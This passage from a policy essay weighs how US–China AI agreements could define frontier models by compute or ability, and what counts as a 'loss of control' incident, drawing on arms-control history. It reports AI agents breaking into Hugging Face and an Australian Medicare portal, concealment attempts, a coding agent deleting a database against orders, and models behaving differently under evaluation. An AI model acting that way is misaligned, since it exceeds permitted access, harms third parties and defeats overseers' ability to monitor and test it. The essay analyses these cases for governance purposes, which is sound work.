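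Deciding what compute to count is harder when a second company does the later training. Under the European guidelines, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's compute, which would be 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP here. An earlier bill had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no such threshold. It counts the original run and any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but doesn't make clear whether a company that modifies another company's model must add that company's compute to its own.

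A model also does arithmetic every time someone uses it, a process engineers call inference. Many recent models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so the same model may be far more capable with more computing power. OpenAI recently claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* credits the claimed result partly to 88 hours of inference, after human insight had narrowed the search. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold rules and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

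*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, though it describes the method as imperfect. If the weights were equal, a model with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the inference compute of another would get the same score. Negotiators would have to agree on the weights and on whose use of the model to measure. Training compute is fixed once training ends, but inference compute depends on how long users let the model think. The same model could therefore count as a frontier model in a military laboratory but not on a phone, much as the American tank-seeking missile is autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how its operator fires it.

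Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, and the small model can then reach similar abilities with much less compute. The European guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away, but not the compute used to train the larger model. New York's first definition would have covered the smaller model because it was trained on a larger one's outputs, but the current definition does not.

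Suppose a company in country A distills a model from a frontier model made in country B. Country B's government would want to count the teacher model's compute, or at least its influence. Country A's government could say, correctly under the European method, that the student model is small. If compute is meant to indicate ability, leaving out the teacher will make the student look weaker than it is. But counting the teacher in full would put almost any student over the threshold, including a weak one that learned from only a few thousand answers.

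Finally, as training methods improve, developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of compute. The size of the gain can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which switching to mixture-of-experts makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A fourfold gain would let a developer match the example model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With a tenfold gain, the developer would need only 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. Two governments could therefore measure the gain honestly at different scales and still disagree about how far to lower a threshold.

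### Defining the frontier by ability

Compute matters mainly because it indicates what a model may be able to do, so negotiators might prefer to define frontier models by their abilities. Under the relative definitions from Brussels and Seoul, a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Read literally, this excludes a model that is slightly worse than the leader, though a loose reading could include the best twenty. A model can also leave the category without changing if someone else releases a better one.

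The United States and China would probably disagree about which models to compare. If "most advanced" means the most advanced in the world, the country whose companies are behind may have no frontier models and therefore no duties. If it means the most advanced in each country, both countries will always have frontier models. The government that was behind would have a reason to prefer the first reading, and the wording would support it.

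Fixed tests avoid this difficulty, but someone has to choose them. California requires large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though only for models that have passed the compute test. In an agreement between rivals, each government might choose the tests for its own companies. One could test whether a model can break into a simulated corporate network without help, while the other could use a multiple-choice exam on computer security. The tests would probably pick out different models, and each government could call its own a reasonable test of hacking ability.

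Test scores also become less useful for identifying frontier models as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the benchmarks in use for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated around GPT-4, meaning that strong models were getting close to the maximum score. An agreement that defined frontier models by their score on one of those tests would soon cover nearly every competent model. The parties would then need a harder test, and each would know which of its own models the new test was likely to cover.

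Pachocki proposes perplexity as a measure that should last longer. It indicates how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and a lower value means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that the company's models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once their log-perplexity fell below 0.8. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* adds that he wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better.

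Measuring perplexity has an advantage over counting operations, because perplexity also falls when a developer finds a more efficient method. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity in a comment that thezvi quotes. But thezvi objects that perplexity measures only the main training run, and that the scores depend on the data and on how each developer divides text into tokens. OpenAI's own graph shows GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, so a definition based on it would treat them as nearly the same model, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on the test text, because a model trained mainly on Chinese would be at a disadvantage on English, and vice versa.

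Any test of ability also requires access to the model. A government can buy access to a foreign company's released model and test it, but it can't do this with a model the company keeps for internal use. California makes large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, but these are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The European definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If an international agreement copied either approach, a foreign government would learn only what the developer or its government chose to disclose about an unreleased model.

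Even full access to a model might not be enough to measure its capabilities. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves differently during testing, its government could report a low score in good faith and be wrong.

### Are compute thresholds obsolete?

A compute threshold can identify a model before it exists, which no test of ability can do. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the European guidelines require them to estimate the compute before they start and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. A promise to take precautions during training would need this kind of threshold.

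Compute is also easier to check than a long list of abilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argued in 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so rules based on compute would not affect most of the industry. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers a criterion that includes it "the most suitable approach at present". It was discussing a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The reasoning applies less strongly to the higher threshold, because it is easier to tell a large model from a small one than to rank the best models.

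The critics have good evidence that particular numbers become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the European threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, too many for a category meant for the most advanced models. Experts and European governments had asked for an update. The Commission had not committed to one, but it had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026).

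A more basic criticism is that compute is a poor guide to danger at any level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". Distillation and inference can both make a model more capable than its training compute suggests, which supports this criticism. Raising the European threshold would reduce the number of models above it but leave more of these models below it.

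The evidence against relying on compute alone is therefore strong, but the evidence against using it at all is weaker because the alternatives have larger gaps. Nobody can test a model that is still being planned, and two rivals would draw the line for "most advanced" in different places. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds are useful for initial screening, "necessary" but "not sufficient". This seems right for regulators, who can order more tests when a model near the threshold looks dangerous. But the United States and China couldn't order each other's companies to run them, so a model just below an agreed number would probably stay outside the agreement.

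A numerical threshold is attractive mainly because it would narrow the argument over which models are covered. A government that wanted to exempt a model from a promise about "advanced" models would only have to say that the model wasn't advanced. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, with agreed rules for counting, it would have to claim a specific figure, which could turn out to be false. The 1987 proposal to set thresholds for missile-defense devices had the same advantage, and the same weakness if neither side could measure what the other had built.

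Governments would also bargain over the threshold with their own companies in mind. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, although independent experts such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. In California, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to address opposition, partly by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Washington and Beijing would each probably favor a threshold just above the next model their own companies planned to release. The Soviet Union got a similar result in SALT II, which set the line between light and heavy missiles exactly at its existing SS-19.

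## What would count as "loss of control" or an incident

Regulators can apply a compute threshold to a model before anyone has trained it, but an incident can be classified only after something goes wrong, and the government that may owe a warning decides what to call it. The published terms of the US–China channel don't define an incident. Officials could borrow a definition from several existing texts on incidents and on loss of control, but these range from texts that would cover a coding assistant deleting a company's database to texts that would cover almost nothing short of a catastrophe.

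### Capability, behavior or outcome

The narrowest definitions of "loss of control" require a particular outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". It treats the unintended behavior of today's systems as a separate problem. The 2025 edition had required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether the term covered cases where recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The new wording includes such cases, but "extremely costly" is also vague, since a cost that would bankrupt a company may be small for a government.

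*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older wording and explicitly includes people giving up control passively. If a country let AI run its power grid until no person knew how to run it, this could be loss of control under the Singapore text even if the AI never resisted anyone. The safety report's chapter on loss of control deals only with systems that actively undermine control.

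Other definitions depend on behavior and cover many more cases. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, quote a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that lists several kinds of loss of control. The list includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators" and ends with one that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The wording leaves unclear whether harm to humanity is required for every item or only for the last. If it is required only for the last, a chatbot that strays from its assigned task counts as out of control, whereas hardly any system has ever met the stricter definition.

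The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as "risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...", as quoted by Stix and colleagues. Companies can sign the code's safety rules to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that the code requires developers always to assess.

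The word "reliably" makes the European definition broad. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a working database after its user told it not to change anything. Under the European wording, the user arguably couldn't reliably direct the system. Under the safety report's wording, nobody lost control, because the system was easy to stop. The "or" in the European wording is also ambiguous, since losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model could mean losing any one of those abilities or all three.

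AI companies mostly look at capabilities. Google DeepMind, for example, has committed to testing for abilities that could help a model "undermine human control". But a model can show these abilities in a laboratory without doing anything wrong, and a weaker model that lacks them can still break into someone else's computers. Company policies also offer governments little to borrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that measures against loss of control were the weakest part of companies' plans for treating risks, with a median score of 6 percent.

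To see how far apart these thresholds are, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them detailed enough to price. The estimated costs ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, their estimate for human extinction. They call anything below about $1.4 billion a "deviation", and the wiped database would fall far below that. A flaw in their scale is that it uses the same cost estimate for an event's severity and for how hard it is to stop, so a harmless program that nobody could delete would barely register, although most people would say that someone had lost control of it.

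### 失控

Chinese texts usually call loss of control 失控, a word that also describes a skidding car, a spreading fire or a lost temper. The loss need not last, since a car that the driver recovers after two seconds was still 失控. The English phrase is no stricter. Stix and colleagues found safety agencies using it for cars rotating sideways, aircraft leaving their flight paths and chronic infections spreading.

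One difference is that "loss of control" invites the question of who lost control, while 失控 easily describes the thing that is out of control without raising that question. The answer can matter a great deal when a company publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone can then download and run a copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can no longer monitor those copies or take them back. Every such release is therefore a loss of control if the "humans" in the European definition are the developer's staff, but usually not if they are whoever runs each copy. Tse and colleagues, who work at the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

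China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in 2025, added a principle about preventing loss of control, according to China Daily (2025). In the same article, the researcher Wang Yingchun described the change as a move from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. The principle gives officials a goal, but it doesn't help them decide whether a particular accident counts as a loss of control. The government has since issued version 3.0, which the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites.

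That report, written mainly by researchers in Beijing, puts loss of control among "catastrophic and existential risks", which is close to the safety report's narrow meaning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a different Chinese approach, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 framework, written with Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" for early warning signs and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, including thresholds for loss of control. A model could therefore trigger a loss-of-control warning while still firmly under human control.

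Translation is therefore a smaller problem here than it was for "super intelligence". A Chinese official and an American official could use equivalent words, each relying on a respectable text from their own country, and one could mean a wiped database while the other means the end of civilization.

### Two intrusions in 2026

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during a safety exercise, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note by the law firm Sparke Helmore.

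The other event happened a month earlier, but its victim took much longer to learn of it. On June 18, or early on June 19 in eastern Australia, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It reached non-public files, which OpenAI said included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor". The agent used an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

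Both were security incidents in the ordinary sense, because a system entered someone else's computers without permission. They were also testing errors, because OpenAI's tests were not supposed to affect outsiders. Whether they count as loss of control depends on the definition.

| Definition | What it depends on | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No | No |
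| EU code of practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Arguable | Arguable |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Behavior outside instructions, rules or intended scope | Yes, unless it must harm humanity | Yes, unless it must harm humanity |
| Google DeepMind's tests | Ability to undermine human control | Depends on tests, not on the event | Depends on tests, not on the event |

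Nobody appears to have had lasting trouble stopping the agents in either case, so both fall outside the safety report's definition. The European wording is harder to apply because OpenAI clearly hadn't directed its agents reliably, but it seems to have kept the ability to shut them down.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) would classify the Hugging Face case and the Medicare access differently. For loss of control, it requires a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and evasion of monitoring together. Reuters reported attempts at concealment in the Hugging Face case, so there may have been evasion, though the motive is open to argument. The public accounts of the Medicare access don't describe any evasion of OpenAI's monitoring.

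OpenAI told Information Age that its models "took actions we did not intend". The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The two accounts don't disagree about any fact, but OpenAI's sounds like a malfunction and Albanese's sounds like defiance. A government reporting an accident by one of its own companies would probably choose the first description, while a government whose website had been entered would choose the second.

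There are good reasons to define "loss of control" narrowly. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the safety report's definition because he is planning for emergencies in which governments might have to shut down networks or even power supplies. Those measures would not be justified for a wiped database. Stix and colleagues also worry that officials who keep hearing false alarms will stop taking the real danger seriously.

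The narrow definition would be close to useless for a warning channel, though. *A Behavioural Framework* points out that genuine loss of control would become fully observable only after containment had failed. By the time a government was sure it couldn't regain control, the other country might already be dealing with the consequences. A warning channel therefore needs a trigger that comes before loss of control in this narrow sense.

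### Three proposed triggers

Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo thought a likely one was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on events that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She added that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

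If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger and Sisson's first category would both have covered the access. Chan's would not, because nobody was hurt and nothing important stopped working. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. An American company's agents entered another American company's systems, and whether this did serious economic harm depends on how one prices the damage and cleanup. Triolo's wording, "in either country", could still cover it, although Beijing would have been told about an incident that didn't affect China.

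The World Internet Conference's definition of an "AI incident" is closer to Chan's idea. It covers events in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or property loss. Because it includes development, a government couldn't exclude an accident by calling it a test. But it requires a consequence, and officials could disagree about whether there was one. One could argue that reading some aggregate statistics infringed nobody's rights, and another could answer that breaking into a government server obviously infringes the government's.

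Chan's trigger has the advantage of keeping messages on the channel rare enough that people pay attention to them. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving agents that did things their users hadn't intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If even a fifth of these cases concerned China, a broader trigger could require Washington to send about 20 awkward messages about one company's agents. Each message might also reveal an unrepaired weakness in a Chinese system, or how capable an unreleased American model was. Triolo himself thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

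A harm threshold is unreliable because a government that wants to hide an incident also estimates its harm. Whether an agent entered a system without permission is closer to a yes-or-no question, though the answer isn't always clear. In September, Marles said that the agents' visits to three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it not public, within at least five government websites.

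Messages in Sisson's second category would have to come from the victim, because no government is going to use the channel to announce its own deliberate attack. The attacker could then reply that one of its companies had been testing an agent and that the attack was an accident. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that agents can break into websites by accident, as he said had happened there, or because somebody wants them to. The two can look the same to the victim. An incident channel would help a government that had made an honest mistake, but a spy agency could also use it to excuse a deliberate attack.

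A government could also apply one trigger to itself and another to its rival. It might say nothing about its own companies' minor intrusions because they did no serious harm, but demand an explanation for every intrusion from the other side because each was unauthorized. Both positions are defensible as long as the text uses only the word "incidents". As with Northland's radar, the test is whether the government would accept its own reading if the other side used it.

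### Who would tell the government?

Even a clear trigger would depend on the domestic reporting rules that Triolo thinks both countries need first. He also expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions.

The United States has some reporting rules at the state level. California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers of any size to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovery. These include loss of control, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare access seems to meet neither test. Even if it had, the report would have gone to the state government, with no guarantee that the federal government would then tell China.

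The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be the natural place in the federal government for the channel's technical staff. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the center focuses mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, whereas South Korea's institute has loss of control in its mandate. An agent that broke into a foreign website would fit the American center's cybersecurity work well enough, but a model that resisted shutdown and attacked no one might not.

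*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that many Chinese AI companies have made voluntary commitments relevant to emergencies. Because these commitments are voluntary, each company decides what counts as serious and how soon to report it. At the national level, the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

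Under the European code, a developer must report to the EU's AI Office within two days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Because these reports go to the AI Office, the rules alone wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. OpenAI could also have argued that the Medicare access wasn't "serious", or that an unreleased model wasn't covered yet.

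### Eighty-three days

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how long OpenAI took to report the incident, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time. The agent entered the portal on June 19. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

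Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, the US–China channel had already been open, and Washington had said nothing until September 10. The table shows in which cases that silence would have been compliant. The five-day limit comes from the European code because none of the three specialists proposed a deadline to VOA.

| Rule | Does it cover the access? | Latest date for a warning | Was silence until September 10 compliant? |
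|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, as in the safety report | No | None | Yes |
| Chan's trigger (serious harm) | No | None | Yes |
| Triolo's trigger, no deadline | Yes | None | Arguably |
| Triolo's trigger, five days from the access | Yes | June 24 | No |
| Triolo's trigger, five days from the company's discovery | Yes | August 17 | No |
| Triolo's trigger, five days from the government's discovery | Yes | Depends on when the company told Washington | Yes, if Washington didn't know before September 5 |

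Sisson's category of research accidents would give the same results as Triolo's trigger. If a Chinese company's agent had entered an American portal, Beijing could have used the same rows of the table.

When the deadline starts matters more than how many days it allows. If it starts at the time of the access, a government could be in the wrong over something nobody had noticed yet. Starting it at discovery is fairer, but favors companies that don't look. OpenAI found the Medicare access only because it searched old runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and a company that hadn't searched would have had nothing to report. "Discovery" is also vague, because the company's records may have contained the evidence since June, while its staff first documented the incident in August. And if the deadline starts when the government discovers the incident, a government can protect itself by never requiring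 its companies to tell it.

Even "notify" can be interpreted in different ways. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 in the morning to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, on September 11, confirmed the weakness on September 15, and took nine days in all to inform the prime minister's office. If the deadline had been September 10, OpenAI could have claimed to have met it even though the agency's staff had not yet seen the email.

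Kwon said the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and because its staff had seen the matter as "a technical situation" for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. This is plausible, and slow reporting is common even where the law requires it. An Australian audit found that 117 of 165 data breach notices from Services Australia itself reached the privacy regulator 50 or more days after the agency knew of the breach, as iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports. But a government hiding an accident could give the same explanation, and the other side would have little to check it against.

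It might not even know there was anything to check. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare access might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. In the model from the Northland example, d was close to zero until OpenAI raised it by sending that email. A clear trigger would have made failing to report the access a breach, but Australia would still have depended on OpenAI to disclose it.

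The delay doesn't seem to have been technically necessary. By October OpenAI was monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. It told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure rules, because without them the company had been trying to invent its own standard.

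## Ways to narrow the room for disputed readings

Negotiators can clarify an unclear term before or after they sign a treaty. They tried several ways on the ABM Treaty, including speed limits in kilometers per second and a commission that met in private to discuss compliance.

### Speeds instead of words

By the early 1990s, the argument over the ABM Treaty had moved from lasers to more ordinary defenses against "theater" missiles, which fly shorter distances than strategic ones. The Pentagon wanted better theater defenses after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty allowed such defenses, but it banned states from giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". It did not define that phrase or "strategic ballistic missile".

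The parties' old benchmark for a strategic missile no longer made sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that in 1972 they had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers as strategic. Twenty years later both countries had retired such missiles, while China had a theater missile, the CSS-2, that could fly 3,500 kilometers. Under the old benchmark, the treaty could have restricted a defense against the CSS-2 even if that defense was of little use against modern strategic missiles.

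When talks began in 1993, the United States proposed treating an interceptor as an ABM weapon only if it had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. That was about the peak speed of the CSS-2, while modern strategic missiles reach at least 7. Russia objected that a defense might work against its missiles without being tested on one. It wanted a lower speed limit for targets and a cap of 3 kilometers per second on the interceptors themselves. The two governments signed a compromise in September 1997.

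| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Targets allowed in tests | Up to 5 km/s and a range of 3,500 km | Same limits |
| Interceptors based in space | None qualify, because the parties treat them all as faster | Banned |
| Who decides whether a system complies with the ABM Treaty | Nobody needs to, if tests stay within the limits | Each government, for its own systems |

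This settled the dispute over slower interceptors. The US Army's main new system flew at about 2.8 kilometers per second, just under the limit, and five of the six core American programs qualified in the same way. The sixth was a Navy system whose interceptors reportedly flew at just under 4.5 kilometers per second. The United States had reviewed that system on its own and found that it complied. Each side could therefore still judge for itself whether the interceptors that worried Russia most were allowed.

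The agreement on faster systems also gave the parties new things to argue about. They promised to consult on questions about such systems, and some Russian observers took this to mean that both sides had to agree before the United States could deploy one. The Clinton administration denied that Russia had a veto. The parties also promised not to deploy theater defenses that posed a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces, but they did not define "realistic." American critics thought this weakened the original treaty, which had banned giving any interceptor the ability to stop even one strategic missile.

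A second group of critics pointed out that an interceptor tested against targets moving at 5 kilometers per second gets gradually worse as target speed rises to 7, rather than suddenly failing. Almost any numerical limit has this problem when the quantity it limits has no natural break.

The agreements never took effect. The Clinton administration had said it would send them to the Senate once the Russian parliament approved START II, a treaty on strategic weapons. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but made its entry into force depend on American ratification of the 1997 agreements. Clinton never submitted them, and George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, so the speed limits were never tested in practice.

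The safe harbor for slower interceptors is the part most worth copying for AI. The United States and China could agree that a promise about "advanced models" doesn't cover any model below a certain amount of training compute, and that anything above it is open to questions. A badly chosen threshold would do less damage this way, because a model above it would not automatically break the promise. The Pentagon used a figure from 1972 similarly, requiring further legal review for missile-defense tests against targets faster than 2 kilometers per second but not forbidding them. The weakness is the same as in 1997, since each government would still judge for itself whether the most capable models complied.

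### A commission for ambiguous situations

The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet representatives normally met twice a year in Geneva. Their job under Article XIII was to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous".

The commission was good at small problems. In 1973 and 1974 the United States noticed a radar from a Soviet air-defense system, the SA-5, apparently tracking strategic missiles in flight, which could have been a forbidden test in an ABM mode. The Soviets answered that the radar was only supporting work at the test range, which the treaty didn't prohibit. American representatives raised the matter in the commission in early 1975, and the activity stopped soon afterward. In 1978 the two sides agreed on criteria for "tested in an ABM mode", a phrase that until then only the United States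 had defined, in a unilateral statement. This is the best outcome in any of the ABM cases, though the Soviet Union gave up little when it stopped using one radar.

The commission didn't settle the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar or the meaning of Agreed Statement D. It had no judge and couldn't overrule either government, so it could settle only the disputes that both were willing to settle.

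Privacy let a government drop a weak position without a public defeat, but it also kept outsiders from checking the result. According to the Congressional Research Service, the criteria agreed in 1978 were still secret in 2000. Some members of Congress also feared that American engineers would "dumb down" legal defenses to avoid long discussions with the Russians. A commission might therefore restrain conduct that nobody had agreed to forbid.

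Washington and Beijing have a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, but no published arrangement for settling what their words mean. 世界新聞網's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, a Chinese-language article from the United States, reports that Bessent presented the dialogue partly as a way to avoid misunderstandings between the two systems. A small permanent group of officials and engineers could settle disagreements over meaning. The group would help most if both sides had to sign its minutes. After Shenzhen, an agreed paragraph about military AI would have been more useful than Bessent's three versions.

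### The Biden Condition

Nunn had accused the Reagan administration of abandoning what the Senate was told in 1972. To prevent a repeat, senators attached the Biden Condition, named after Senator Joe Biden, when they voted on the INF Treaty in May 1988. It required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it when the Senate gave its consent. The main evidence of that shared understanding is the treaty's text, followed by what the president's representatives authoritatively told senators about its meaning. A president who wants a different interpretation needs the Senate's consent or a new law.

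If the Senate had attached a condition like this in 1972, Laird's testimony would have bound Reagan, and Sofaer's research in the secret negotiating record would have been mostly irrelevant. Reagan ratified the INF Treaty but objected that such a condition couldn't change the Constitution's division of powers. The Senate has reaffirmed the principle in later arms control treaties.

The condition did not restrain Moscow, which had taken no part in the Senate's hearings, and it could put the United States at a disadvantage. If American officials overstated what the Soviets had accepted, as Senator Wilson believed they had in 1972, the president would have to follow their stricter version while the Soviet Union followed only the treaty.

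Senators used a better method for another doubt about the same treaty, which was whether it covered missiles carrying future kinds of weapons, such as lasers. A similar question had caused much of the trouble in the ABM Treaty. American testimony alone could have answered it for the Senate, but the two governments exchanged notes in Geneva before the vote, confirming that the treaty covered such missiles, and that answer bound them both.

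Legislators can also fix a meaning so firmly that nothing is left to negotiate. In 1995 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have written the American line between theater and strategic missile defenses into law. Any different line negotiated with Russia would have conflicted with that law. The final version of the bill allowed the talks to continue.

The US–China statements on AI aren't treaties, so the Senate has no vote on them. A committee could still ask Bessent which of his three versions the administration accepts. His answer would make it politically harder for the United States to choose a looser version later, but it wouldn't commit China to anything.

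### Examples, translations and annexes

A list of examples can settle the obvious cases even when nobody can write a good definition, but it may not settle the disputed ones. SALT II defined "heavy bombers" partly by naming two American types, the B-52 and the B-1, and two Soviet ones. The definition also covered any future bomber that could do the same job at least as well. Negotiators therefore didn't need to agree on a minimum range or weight. But they couldn't agree on whether to list the Soviet Backfire, which the Americans thought could reach the United States. It stayed off the list, and the Soviet Union gave separate assurances about it.

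A list also suggests that whatever it omits is allowed, as Chayes and Chayes warned about detailed rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this by banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not its annex lists the chemical. The annex mainly determines which chemicals governments have to declare and open to inspection. After someone used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the parties added chemicals of that family to the annex without renegotiating the treaty, which already banned their use as weapons. But the general ban depends on a chemical's intended purpose, and a government can misrepresent purpose, as the Soviet Union did with its Krasnoyarsk radar.

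The US–China channel could use the same combination. The general rule might require each government to warn the other about serious AI incidents affecting it. An annex would list events that always count, such as an AI agent entering non-public files on the other government's computers. The Medicare access would count if the portal were Chinese or American, regardless of how serious anyone thought the harm was. Technical staff could add new examples every year, but either government could block an addition, and it would have a strong reason to do so if its own companies had just caused an embarrassing new kind of accident.

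A bilateral agreement on AI would also need terms that mean the same thing in English and Chinese. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* warned in November about 智能爆发. This can mean an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". A promise to slow down if one occurred might therefore take effect years earlier in one language than in the other.

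Some of the groundwork for agreeing on terms exists. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019, according to a 2026 report by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Each side has published three reports on AI terms. An agreement could go further and include a table of equivalent terms, so that "control" always corresponds to 控制 and not sometimes to the arguably looser 管控. This would be easy unless the two sides could agree only because their terms differed. Beijing avoided a quarrel over "super intelligence" by using its own name for the talks, and a table would have forced it to either accept an equivalent of the American term or dispute it.

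### Warning before acting

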